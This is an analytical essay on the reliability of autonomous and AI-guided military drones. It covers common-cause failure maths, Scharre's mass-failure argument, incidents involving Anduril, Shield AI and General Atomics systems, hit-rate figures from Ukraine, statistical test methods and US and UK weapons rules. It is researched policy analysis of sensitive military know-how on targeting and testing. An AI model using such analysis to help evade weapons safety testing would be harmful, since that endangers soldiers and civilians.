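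Learned components can also fail without warning, as the network in the model car did. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that neither operators nor current systems can consistently spot such errors in time. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her, and its accelerometers registered the collision. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings blames computer vision that keeps no memory of what it has seen, although the decision to pull over may have been programmed rather than learned.

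Hardware failures can also go unnoticed. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, because a repair tag covered its indicator light, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open, because its light had failed. Engineers can fit a better light to a valve, but it is much harder to build an indicator that shows when a model's label is wrong, because it would need the right label for comparison. A separate detector can sometimes recognise that an input is unusual.

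### Ten drones in one salvo

Suppose that a commander launches ten drones and each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one salvo in ten billion (0.1<sup>10</sup>). Now suppose that a fifth of each drone's failure probability comes from a cause that affects all ten at once, such as a camouflage pattern that their shared network cannot recognise. That cause is present in 2 per cent of salvos (0.2 × 0.1), and every drone fails in those salvos. Each drone is as reliable as before, but a complete failure is now about 200 million times as likely.

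Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If *p* is the failure probability of one drone, β the shared fraction and *n* the number of drones, then

P(all fail) = βp + (1 − βp) · q<sup>n</sup>

where *q* = (p − βp)/(1 − βp) is the probability that a drone fails when the shared cause is absent. In the example *q* is about 0.082, so with ten drones the second term is negligible and only the 2 per cent remains.

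This risk does not show in the average, because a salvo loses one drone on average with or without the shared cause. The shared cause even raises the proportion of salvos with no failures from 35 to 42 per cent, because it concentrates the failures in fewer salvos. A commander who had seen only a dozen salvos might well therefore prefer the fleet with the shared weakness.

Adding more drones soon brings little benefit, as with backup units that share a battery. If the drones all attack one target, a second drone cuts the risk of complete failure from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and a third cuts it to 2.1 per cent. If they failed independently, the risk would fall to 1 per cent and then 0.1 per cent. A backup of a different design would reduce the risk further, but UNIDIR warns that backups can also cause accidents, because they make a system harder to understand and encourage operators to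 take more risks.

A fleet can fail together without a sudden event that disables it. Suppose the same drones fail 2 per cent of the time on nine days out of ten and 82 per cent of the time on the tenth, when snow covers the targets. The average failure rate is still 10 per cent, and on any one day each drone fails independently of the others. But on a snowy day the probability that all ten fail is 0.82<sup>10</sup>, or about 14 per cent, so all ten fail in about 1.4 per cent of salvos overall. Distribution shift alone can therefore produce nearly the same risk as the camouflage.

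The figure of one fifth is invented, and the true fraction will differ between fleets. Ten drones approaching a village from different directions receive different images, so some may misidentify a borderline target that others identify correctly. Developers can also reduce the overlap between models. The researcher Kateryna Bondar explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) that developers in Ukraine often retrain a model for one sector of the front and one type of drone. A weakness in a model retrained for Bakhmut might then be absent elsewhere. However, most of these models derive from the same free software, and the drones in a single salvo probably run the same version.

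### Scharre's argument about mass failure

Shared failures are central to Scharre's case for caution about autonomous weapons. He measures a weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can stop it. This depends on the warhead, the number of shots, how far and how long the weapon can travel, and whether someone approves each attack.

Scharre isolates the effect of autonomy by imagining the same radar-seeking sensor, with the same recognition error, in four weapons. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. A reusable drone that asked for approval before each strike would be about as limited as the HARM, because the operator could refuse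 the next request. A reusable drone that did not ask could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. With 50 such drones carrying four missiles each, one recognition error could lead to 200 wrong attacks.

Scharre calls human mistakes "idiosyncratic". Two soldiers in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. If 1,000 gunners each have a 1 per cent chance of firing on a friendly vehicle, about ten will do so, and hardly ever more than 20. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of one program make this error under a condition that arises 1 per cent of the time. The average is also ten, but one time in 100 all of them fire on a friendly vehicle, and the rest of the time none do.

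The second case is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of errors. For the crew of a single vehicle, what happens to the others makes no difference. For an army or a government, harm probably does grow faster, because a force can absorb ten accidental strikes and a rival state may accept an apology for one missile, but a thousand wrong strikes at once could lose a battle or start a war. Scharre therefore concludes that autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than human-controlled ones even if they failed less often.

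Ordinary software bugs are also shared between copies of a system. Every Patriot with the same software had the same clock error, and that software wasn't trained on data. Scharre's argument doesn't depend on machine learning either. He lists hacking and simple software errors among the possible causes of failure, and his Harpy example would work with a handwritten targeting program. His argument is a strong one about taking people out of the decision, but it is weaker when applied to neural networks.

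His contrast with people also needs qualification. Soldiers with the same training can make the same mistake, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system. Remotely piloted drones share the radio spectrum, so one powerful jammer can stop a whole group of them whatever their pilots decide. Onboard guidance removes that common cause of failure but adds another if the drones all run the same model.

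Failures of programmed and learned software differ mostly in degree, though the difference can be large. The Patriot's error grew with the hours since the last restart, so batteries restarted at different times would not have lost accuracy together. Learned components often fail because of something in the scene, and drones in the same place on the same afternoon see much the same scene, so they can fail together. An enemy can also create that scene deliberately. When engineers find a bug in a program, they can usually work out from the code which other units it will affect and when, but they can rarely do this with a neural network.

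### Repairs and track records

Replacing a chafed wire does not change the rest of an aircraft, and correcting a program usually changes little else, provided the programmers find every place that needs the correction. Retraining, however, adjusts numbers throughout a network, so a detector that learns to recognise tanks in snow may get worse at recognising them in mud. Developers can avoid this side effect by leaving the network unchanged and adding a handwritten rule, such as one that forbids attacks when snow covers the ground. Such a rule is easy to check but covers only the condition its author anticipated.

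Once developers have fixed an error in shared software, they can copy the corrected program to the whole fleet, whereas instructors have to teach every other pilot what one pilot learns from a mistake. Cummings reports that Waymo had to recall all its self-driving vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. Because the cars share a design, the error spread to all of them, but the company can also correct them all with one new version. Cummings classes the error as a planning mistake and does not say whether the planning software was learned.

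A good performance record is useful only if future conditions resemble past ones. A conventional program that has handled an input correctly will handle the identical input correctly again, and so will a frozen network. But a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, and the network may treat a very similar image differently. A record from one theatre is also a poor guide to performance in another, and a peacetime record doesn't show how the weapon performs against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

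### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent accidents with uncrewed military vehicles offer a check on the table, because reporters and officials have often linked them to autonomy or AI.

The best documented case is the loss of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. It crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, called it premature to speculate about the circumstances. Six weeks later, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash. The company had changed the software, and technical authorities had endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force.

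The faulty autopilot was new. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) quotes the company's president, David Alexander, as saying that it had made only about 43 flights, compared with close to 700,000 for the standard autopilot on the company's slower, long-endurance drones. The standard autopilot's record was no guide to the reliability of the new one, which had to handle hard turns. *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force colonel, defended the aircraft programme as one designed to learn, even by "failing forward".

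Nothing published implicates a learned component. According to the magazine, the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for the programme. Alexander said the autopilot uses non-linear inversion, a classical control technique. The autopilot starts from the desired movement and works backwards, through a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control settings that should produce it. If the aircraft's weight in the model were 10 per cent too low, the autopilot would command roughly 10 per cent too little lift. The public statements do not give the size or direction of the actual error.

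A learned policy can go wrong in much the same way when a heavier payload changes a drone's dynamics, since in both cases the commands suit a different aircraft. General Atomics could afterwards identify weight and centre of gravity as the two quantities that were wrong, but a learned policy may not contain them as separate numbers that anyone could correct.

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another autonomous boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In another Navy mishap weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by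 Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both incidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

That account comes from one anonymous source and doesn't mention a learned component. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. A breakdown between two companies' programs is a familiar kind of software failure, and it can happen even when each program works perfectly by itself.

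Several failures of systems made by Anduril, a US defence company, came to light in November 2025, and they have little in common apart from the manufacturer. Two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one after falling about 2,400 metres, and neither crash has a published cause. A Ghost X reconnaissance drone spun out of control during an exercise in Germany in January 2025, which the company blamed on a rotor malfunction, according to DroneXL. Earlier Ghosts had struggled with Russian jamming in Ukraine. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* also reports a mechanical problem that damaged the engine of an uncrewed jet, and an interceptor drone crash that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

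The incident most relevant to mass failure happened at sea in May 2025, when the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces the Wall Street Journal's account, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. By either count, this was a shared failure of the kind Scharre feared, though the boats stopped instead of attacking. The published accounts also describe a configuration problem or a software fault, not a failure in a trained network.

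Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed, so the claim is hard to assess. In a longer reply, which Chomsky quotes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company wrote "we do fail … a lot" and presented this as the purpose of testing. It cited another Altius trial, in which checks had revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil. Engineers fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later.

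Shield AI's V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands vertically, has the worst reported record of these systems, and its failures are the least explained. Two people told Reuters that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's internal fleet crashed beyond repair during tests or training over 18 months (Jeans, *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military*). The company paused flights in February 2026 to investigate a cluster of crashes, one of which burned more than 40 acres of Texas grassland, but it has not published its findings.

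Shield AI replied that mishaps are common for such drones, that customers had experienced only ten since early 2025, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If those hours include the internal fleet, 50 crashes mean at least one for every 360 flight hours, because some of the hours date from before the crashes. Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its mishap reports. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If Miller is right, even the internal record would be a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

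The closest case to a possible recognition failure is a July 2025 test of a Shield AI function meant to detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees in a Cessna had to steer away after realising that the V-BAT had not detected them. Jeans does not report whether the function used a trained network, so calling this a machine-learning failure would be a guess. The V-BAT's navigation is not obviously learned either. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the version tested in Ukraine in 2024 estimated its position with factor graph optimisation, a mathematical method for finding the position and speed that best fit all the sensor readings. That version flew successfully against seven jammers at once. The cause of the propeller injury to a Romanian naval official in May 2026 is disputed. Shield AI blamed a breach of safety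 procedures, while Romania's defence ministry said that it was too early to judge.

Databases of AI incidents can blur these distinctions. The OECD's incident monitor lists the V-BAT crashes and injuries in *Shield AI's V-BAT Drone Causes Injuries Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) because it classes the drone, an uncrewed aircraft with some autonomy, as an AI system. It includes *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) for similar reasons. The monitor's labels identify the kind of machine involved, not the cause, so counting every entry as a machine learning failure would mean including a severed finger and a broken rotor.

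No learned component is among the published causes, but this is weak evidence that learned components are safe. Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of AI in weapons was still rule-based, which would leave few failures of learned components to find, although the use of learned guidance on small drones was growing quickly. Several of the crashes have no public explanation. Investigators might also never record a recognition error as such if the hardware stayed intact and the software kept running.

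### Hit rates and the right baseline

The case for guidance software rests largely on one reported improvement in the success rate of drone strikes. Bondar's CSIS study puts this rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study describes this as three to four times the chance of success, although its figures allow for 3.5 to 8 times. It also estimates that one or two drones with autonomous navigation can achieve what takes eight or nine without it.

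The figures come from interviews rather than published mission data. Bondar writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. These people know the drones well, but they may have an interest in reporting a large improvement, because the companies sell guidance systems and the units want more of them. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, for a module from The Fourth Law costing about $70, based on preliminary data from one brigade. Bondar interviewed The Fourth Law's founder, so the two reports may not be independent.

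Other accounts support the low starting point better than the high end. Anduril gives hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent for many drones under heavy jamming. Small Wars Journal (2026) also reports that FPV drones struggle to achieve reliable results, but warns that the data are fragmentary. A soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly with vehicles on uneven ground. Trench Art is far more positive, and says AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem after it spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range drones in 2026. The technology may have improved between the two accounts, or they may describe different products.

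Even if the figures are accurate, it is unclear what they measure. Bondar reports that most FPV *missions* succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but gives the 70 to 80 per cent as a rate of successful *engagements*. If half of the drones were lost before their pilots could lock onto a target, a 75 per cent success rate for engagements would be only 37.5 per cent for missions. A hit also means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, so the guided drones may have gone to better units or been used against easier targets.

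The figures also measure only part of what an autonomous weapon does. They come from last-mile targeting, in which a pilot chooses the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A higher hit rate means the drone reaches that target more often, but the figures do not measure how often software would choose the right target by itself.

An average pilot in heavy jamming is an easy baseline to beat. Bondar's interviewees gave highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent, which reduces the advantage of guidance to between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the remaining advantage probably comes from guided drones' ability to keep working after the radio link is lost. Russia dealt with the same problem by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press was far more effective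 than AI-based targeting. Where a cable is practical, a fair comparison is between a guided drone and one flown over a cable, whose pilot does not lose video.

For safety, misses matter as much as hits. A piloted drone that loses its link often crashes in a field, while a guided drone that switches to the wrong object may hit that object squarely. If piloted drones succeed 15 per cent of the time and guided ones 75 per cent, piloted drones miss about 5.7 times for each target destroyed and guided drones about 0.33 times. Guided drones would then do more accidental damage per target destroyed only if their average miss were more than 17 times as harmful. That margin is large, but nobody can tell whether real systems stay within it without records of what drones hit when they miss.

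Older munitions are another standard for comparison. Small Wars Journal reports that FPV drones have replaced artillery in most sectors as the preferred weapon against soldiers, vehicles and dugouts near the front. An unguided shell cannot misidentify an ambulance as an armoured vehicle in flight, but it can land well away from its aim point and hit the ambulance anyway. Replacing a barrage with one accurate drone could therefore protect people nearby, even if the drone sometimes chose the wrong target.

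The most useful baseline is what the commander would have done without the guided drone. Often the commander would have used a piloted drone or a barrage, in which case better guidance may reduce accidental harm. But a commander who would not use nine drones on a single lorry may be willing to use one or two guided ones. Without guidance there would then have been no attack, so even if the drone has a high hit rate, any civilian it hits by mistake is an additional victim.

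## What testing can and cannot show

Few armies publish what their guided drones hit when they miss their targets, so evidence of how often a drone goes wrong must come mainly from tests. Testers fire a weapon many times, count the failures and estimate a failure rate for future missions. They can trust the estimate more if they fire the weapon more times and if the test conditions closely resemble those of the missions.

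### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* on each firing, and no firing affects another. The probability of *n* firings without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value for which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

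p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after n live firings without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is about 10 per cent after 30 firings, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires firing ten times as many weapons.

The 95 per cent confidence is a property of the test, not the probability that a weapon which passed meets the bound. A weapon whose failure rate is above the bound has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, but a developer who tests many bad designs will still see some pass. A weapon that fails in 5 per cent of firings has about a one in five chance of completing 30 firings without a failure.

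The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two, so a weapon that fails once in 300 firings has an upper bound of 1.6 per cent.

Only firings in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If an ambulance was in view in 30 of the 300 firings, the bound on the chance that the drone attacks an ambulance when one is in view is 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. Firings on a range with only tanks give no evidence about that chance.

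The firings also have to be independent, but testers often make them less so to save money. The drones in the earlier example fail 2 per cent of the time on days without snow and 82 per cent of the time on the one day in ten with snow, which averages 10 per cent. Thirty firings on 30 randomly chosen days would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time, which matches the rule. Thirty firings on one randomly chosen day would all succeed 49 per cent of the time, because the day probably has no snow, yet the test report would show the same 30 successes.

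### Hundreds of millions of miles

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem earlier. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

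The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the companies collected the miles by carrying paying passengers. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. By the end of September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million such miles, and the company later released the data. This is a strong result for injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, since at RAND's rate human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

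Even a record of that size can hide a fault that shows up in one situation, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Encounters with school buses whose lights are flashing make up a small part of a year's driving, so the fault hardly changed the average. The average therefore doesn't measure the risk to a child stepping off the bus.

Weapons developers could accumulate 3,000 missions quickly in Ukraine, which uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS, but records of how each mission ended are scarce. A strike drone destroys itself and its onboard data, so someone has to establish afterwards what it hit and whether it was supposed to. Ukraine also fields around 400 types of drone, with different cameras, airframes and software, so a clean record for one type is weak evidence about another. CSIS recommends systematic analysis after every mission, which would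 improve these estimates more than another few hundred firings on a range.

### The conditions nobody tested

All of this assumes that tests and missions draw on the same mix of conditions. Suppose a drone completes 1,000 trials without a failure, which puts the upper bound at 0.3 per cent. Then suppose that 5 per cent of real missions take place in conditions that the trials never included, such as snow, and that the drone could fail every time there. The failure rate could then be as high as

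0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%

This is nearly 18 times the bound from the trials. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower the figure. It would still be just over 5 per cent after 10,000 trials without a failure, because none of them would test the system in snow.

By moving a few trials to snow, testers can cut the worst case by almost nine tenths without adding any firings. If they fire 950 times in ordinary conditions and 50 times in snow, all without a failure, the bound is about 0.32 per cent in ordinary conditions and 6 per cent in snow. Weighted by how common each condition is, these add up to about 0.6 per cent. The confidence is a little lower, at least 90 per cent instead of 95, because either bound could be wrong.

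Testing can cover only the conditions testers have thought of. Nobody knows what share of future missions will involve other conditions, and an enemy who learns which ones were not tested can make them more common. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to document their training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would let a buyer identify some of the untested conditions, though it would not make them less common.

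A commander can also reduce the uncertainty by restricting how the weapon is used. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends limits on an autonomous system's task, environment, area and time of operation, since these make the consequences easier to predict. If commanders keep the drone out of snow, its performance in snow does not matter. The estimate then depends on whether they follow that rule and whether the weather forecast is right.

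The Red Cross report also distinguishes two properties that tend to be confused in test results: reliability, which is how often a system fails, and predictability, which is how well one can know in advance what it will do in a particular circumstance. A detector with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent is reliable, but a commander about to send it over a particular village in fog wants to know how it will behave there, and a rate averaged over 1,000 trials elsewhere can't show that.

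### Searching a simulator for rare failures

A simulated crash costs almost nothing, so developers can run millions of flights in a simulator. Simple random simulation is still inefficient when failures are rare. If one flight in 1,000 meets a strong gust, and the drone crashes on one in 100 of those flights and on no others, it crashes once in 100,000 flights. The developers would then need about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes.

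*Importance sampling* gets there faster by making the dangerous conditions common and correcting for it afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Choose a new distribution, *q*, in which the dangerous conditions turn up often. Here, let half of the simulated flights have a strong gust.
2. Run the simulation with conditions drawn from *q* instead of the realistic distribution, *p*.
3. Give every crash a weight, p(x)/q(x), which is how much rarer its conditions *x* are in reality than in the simulation. For a strong gust this is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.
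4. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of runs.

In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have a strong gust, and about 50 of those end in a crash. Weighting each crash by 0.002 gives an estimated crash rate of 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. Simulating gusts at their natural frequency would take about 500 times as many runs to produce the same number of crashes.

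The example is easy because the developers already knew that gusts were the problem. Developers who don't know the problem in advance can use a computer to search for a good *q*. It runs a first batch, keeps the flights that came closest to disaster, shifts the sampling towards the conditions in those flights, and repeats. Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues did this in 2018 with a self-driving car in simulated motorway traffic, where the other cars imitated recorded human drivers. Their method was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation, which is useful but far below the factor of 500 in the example.

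A badly chosen *q* can also produce a misleading estimate. Suppose the drone has a second weakness that appears in calm air. One crash there carries a weight of about 2, so it adds about 2/10,000 to the estimate, 20 times the whole contribution of the gusts. If no such crash occurs in the 10,000 runs, the developers report a reassuringly low estimate and have no sign that anything is missing.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for the system to fail, but doesn't estimate how often failures happen. At each moment of a simulated flight, a search program chooses disturbances such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The program receives a large reward if the flight ends in a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. The penalty is usually the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the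 probabilities, so the path to failure with the best total score is the most probable one.

Suppose one path to a crash takes three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another takes a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program should prefer the first path, at 1 in 1,000, although a human tester might have tried the more dramatic single disturbance first. Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford and its partners developed the method on ACAS X, a system that warns aircrew of a coming collision. It suits a drone with a learned policy because the search uses only the drone's observable behaviour and needs no access to the inside of the network. If the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have been too short.

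Both methods find only the failures of the simulated drone. The 3-inch racing drone described earlier did far worse in real flights than in simulation, so no search of that simulator would have given its real failure rate. A simulator can also produce crashes that would never happen in real flight, and developers may spend weeks fixing them.

Simulation can't replace live flights as proof that the simulator leaves nothing out. Suppose the simulator gives a failure rate of one in 100,000 flights but omits low sun shining into the camera, which in reality makes the drone fail on one flight in 1,000. The real failure rate is then about a hundred times the simulated one. To rule out an omission of that size with 95 per cent confidence, the developers need 3,000 real flights without a failure under representative conditions, the same number the rule of three gives without a simulator. Simulation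 can still help testers choose the conditions for those flights, and it can expose faults cheaply before any hardware flies.

Cummings reaches a similar view from the record of self-driving cars. She warns that developers who rely on simulation alone could overlook catastrophic faults, and wants governments to pay for physical test ranges for AI.

### What survives retraining

Every figure so far applies to one frozen network. When the developers retrain it, the result is a different network, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts at zero. A force that updates its detector monthly and wants to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent each time would need 300 test firings a month.

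Developers run *regression tests* to check whether a new version still handles the cases that the old one got right. For a detector, they run both versions on a large set of labelled images. This takes little effort and catches many side effects, such as worse detection in mud after training on snow. Recorded data works less well for testing a steering policy, because a recorded flight contains only the images that resulted from the old policy's actions. A new policy that steers differently would produce different images, so testers have to fly the new policy, at least in a simulator.

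A test set also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between models. A network that gets 1 per cent of cases wrong has about a 37 per cent chance of making no errors on a set of 100 cases. If the developers train 20 such networks, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score, and they will be tempted to ship it. They need to test the chosen network on cases they did not use to choose it.

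Bayesian methods offer a more orderly way to carry evidence over from an old model to a new one. The engineer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as results come in. One simple version gives old trials less weight. For example, if the old model had 3,000 clean firings, the new one has 300, and each old firing counts for a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 600 firings and the bound is about 0.5 per cent. Ignoring the old trials would give 1 per cent, and counting them in full would give 0.09 per cent.

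After a model is retrained, engineers may count a fraction of the old model's test data as evidence of the new model's reliability. The old data cannot show how large that fraction should be, so an engineer who wants a high reliability estimate can get one by choosing a generous fraction. A history of earlier updates helps because it shows how often retraining has broken something, but it helps less if the next update is of a new kind.

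A short test after an update is good at detecting a large rise in a weapon's failure rate but poor at detecting a small one, as a Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the update has raised the failure rate to 20 per cent, and that otherwise the rate is still close to zero. After 30 firings without a failure, that chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. But if they suspect a rise to 1 per cent, the same 30 firings only lower the chance from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent, because a weapon with a 1 per cent failure rate gets through 30 firings without a failure about three times in four. A small rise across a large fleet may still kill more people than a fault so obvious that the drone is not launched again.

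### What the rules demand

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires the armed services to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, until there is "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected and seldom fail. The directive doesn't attach a number to "sufficient", so one official might accept 300 firings without a failure while another might want far more. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering.

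Its definition of failure is sensibly broad, covering decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A contractor therefore can't excuse a wrong strike by saying the network wasn't trained for snow. The definition also allows some risk, since minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

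Several of the testing rules bear directly on learned components:

- After initial operational testing, the services must test further changes to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features. They are to use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.
- They must watch for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way crews use the weapon, and decide when these call for more tests.
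- Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that the developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive's duty to allow quick reprogramming is in tension with its duty to test. Quick reprogramming is valuable when, for example, the enemy repaints its vehicles, but a model retrained within a day will have little test evidence of its own. The directive does not specify how much testing an urgent fix can skip.

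Most new autonomous weapons also need a legal review and the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A routine monthly retraining would probably not require a new review, although a year of such updates could make the network very different from the one the officials reviewed.

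The Department of Defense exempts many weapons from review by these senior officials. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator chooses the target, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects and not people. A drone with last-mile targeting would normally be exempt, so its tracking network has to pass the ordinary tests but not the senior review, even though it can still switch from a tank to a tractor in the last second. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt. Those weapons must still be tested, but the senior officials no longer check that the testing was done.

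Lower-level documents give more detailed guidance than the directive. A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, ordinary crews use a finished weapon under realistic conditions. A guidebook from February 2025 covers the developmental tests that come earlier, while engineers are still changing the design.

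In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of the office's work duplicated what others did. Under the directive, the office approves the operational test plans of major programmes, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and decides how much new testing a changed system needs. About half as many people now have to apply the same rules, while learned software is multiplying the number of changes. The armed services' own testers might fill the gap, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapon, and the office exists because Congress did not want to rely on them alone.

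In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to have become public since, so the 2023 version remains the one to go by. The memorandum also requires a review every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up the adoption of AI while assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable.

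Senator Ruben Gallego doubts that both will happen at once. In a letter to Hegseth, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked whether the Pentagon had analysed how hasty changes might endanger American troops. He also raised the possibility, which tests seldom cover, that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the host country restricts or closes American bases. CSIS argues that waiting is also dangerous, since Russia learns from every engagement, and recommends experiments in American exercises now. The two positions are closer than they seem, because exercises produce evidence, provided that the services record the failures and somebody has the authority to act on them.

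JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rules on dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI throughout the armed forces, not just in weapons. It makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for how that part uses AI. Because the American directive is based on autonomy rather than on the technology used, it would cover a Harpy with handwritten targeting code, which the British rules would not obviously cover. A learned tracker in a drone whose pilot picks the target would clearly fall under the British rules but would avoid the most demanding American review.

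### Anthropic and the Pentagon

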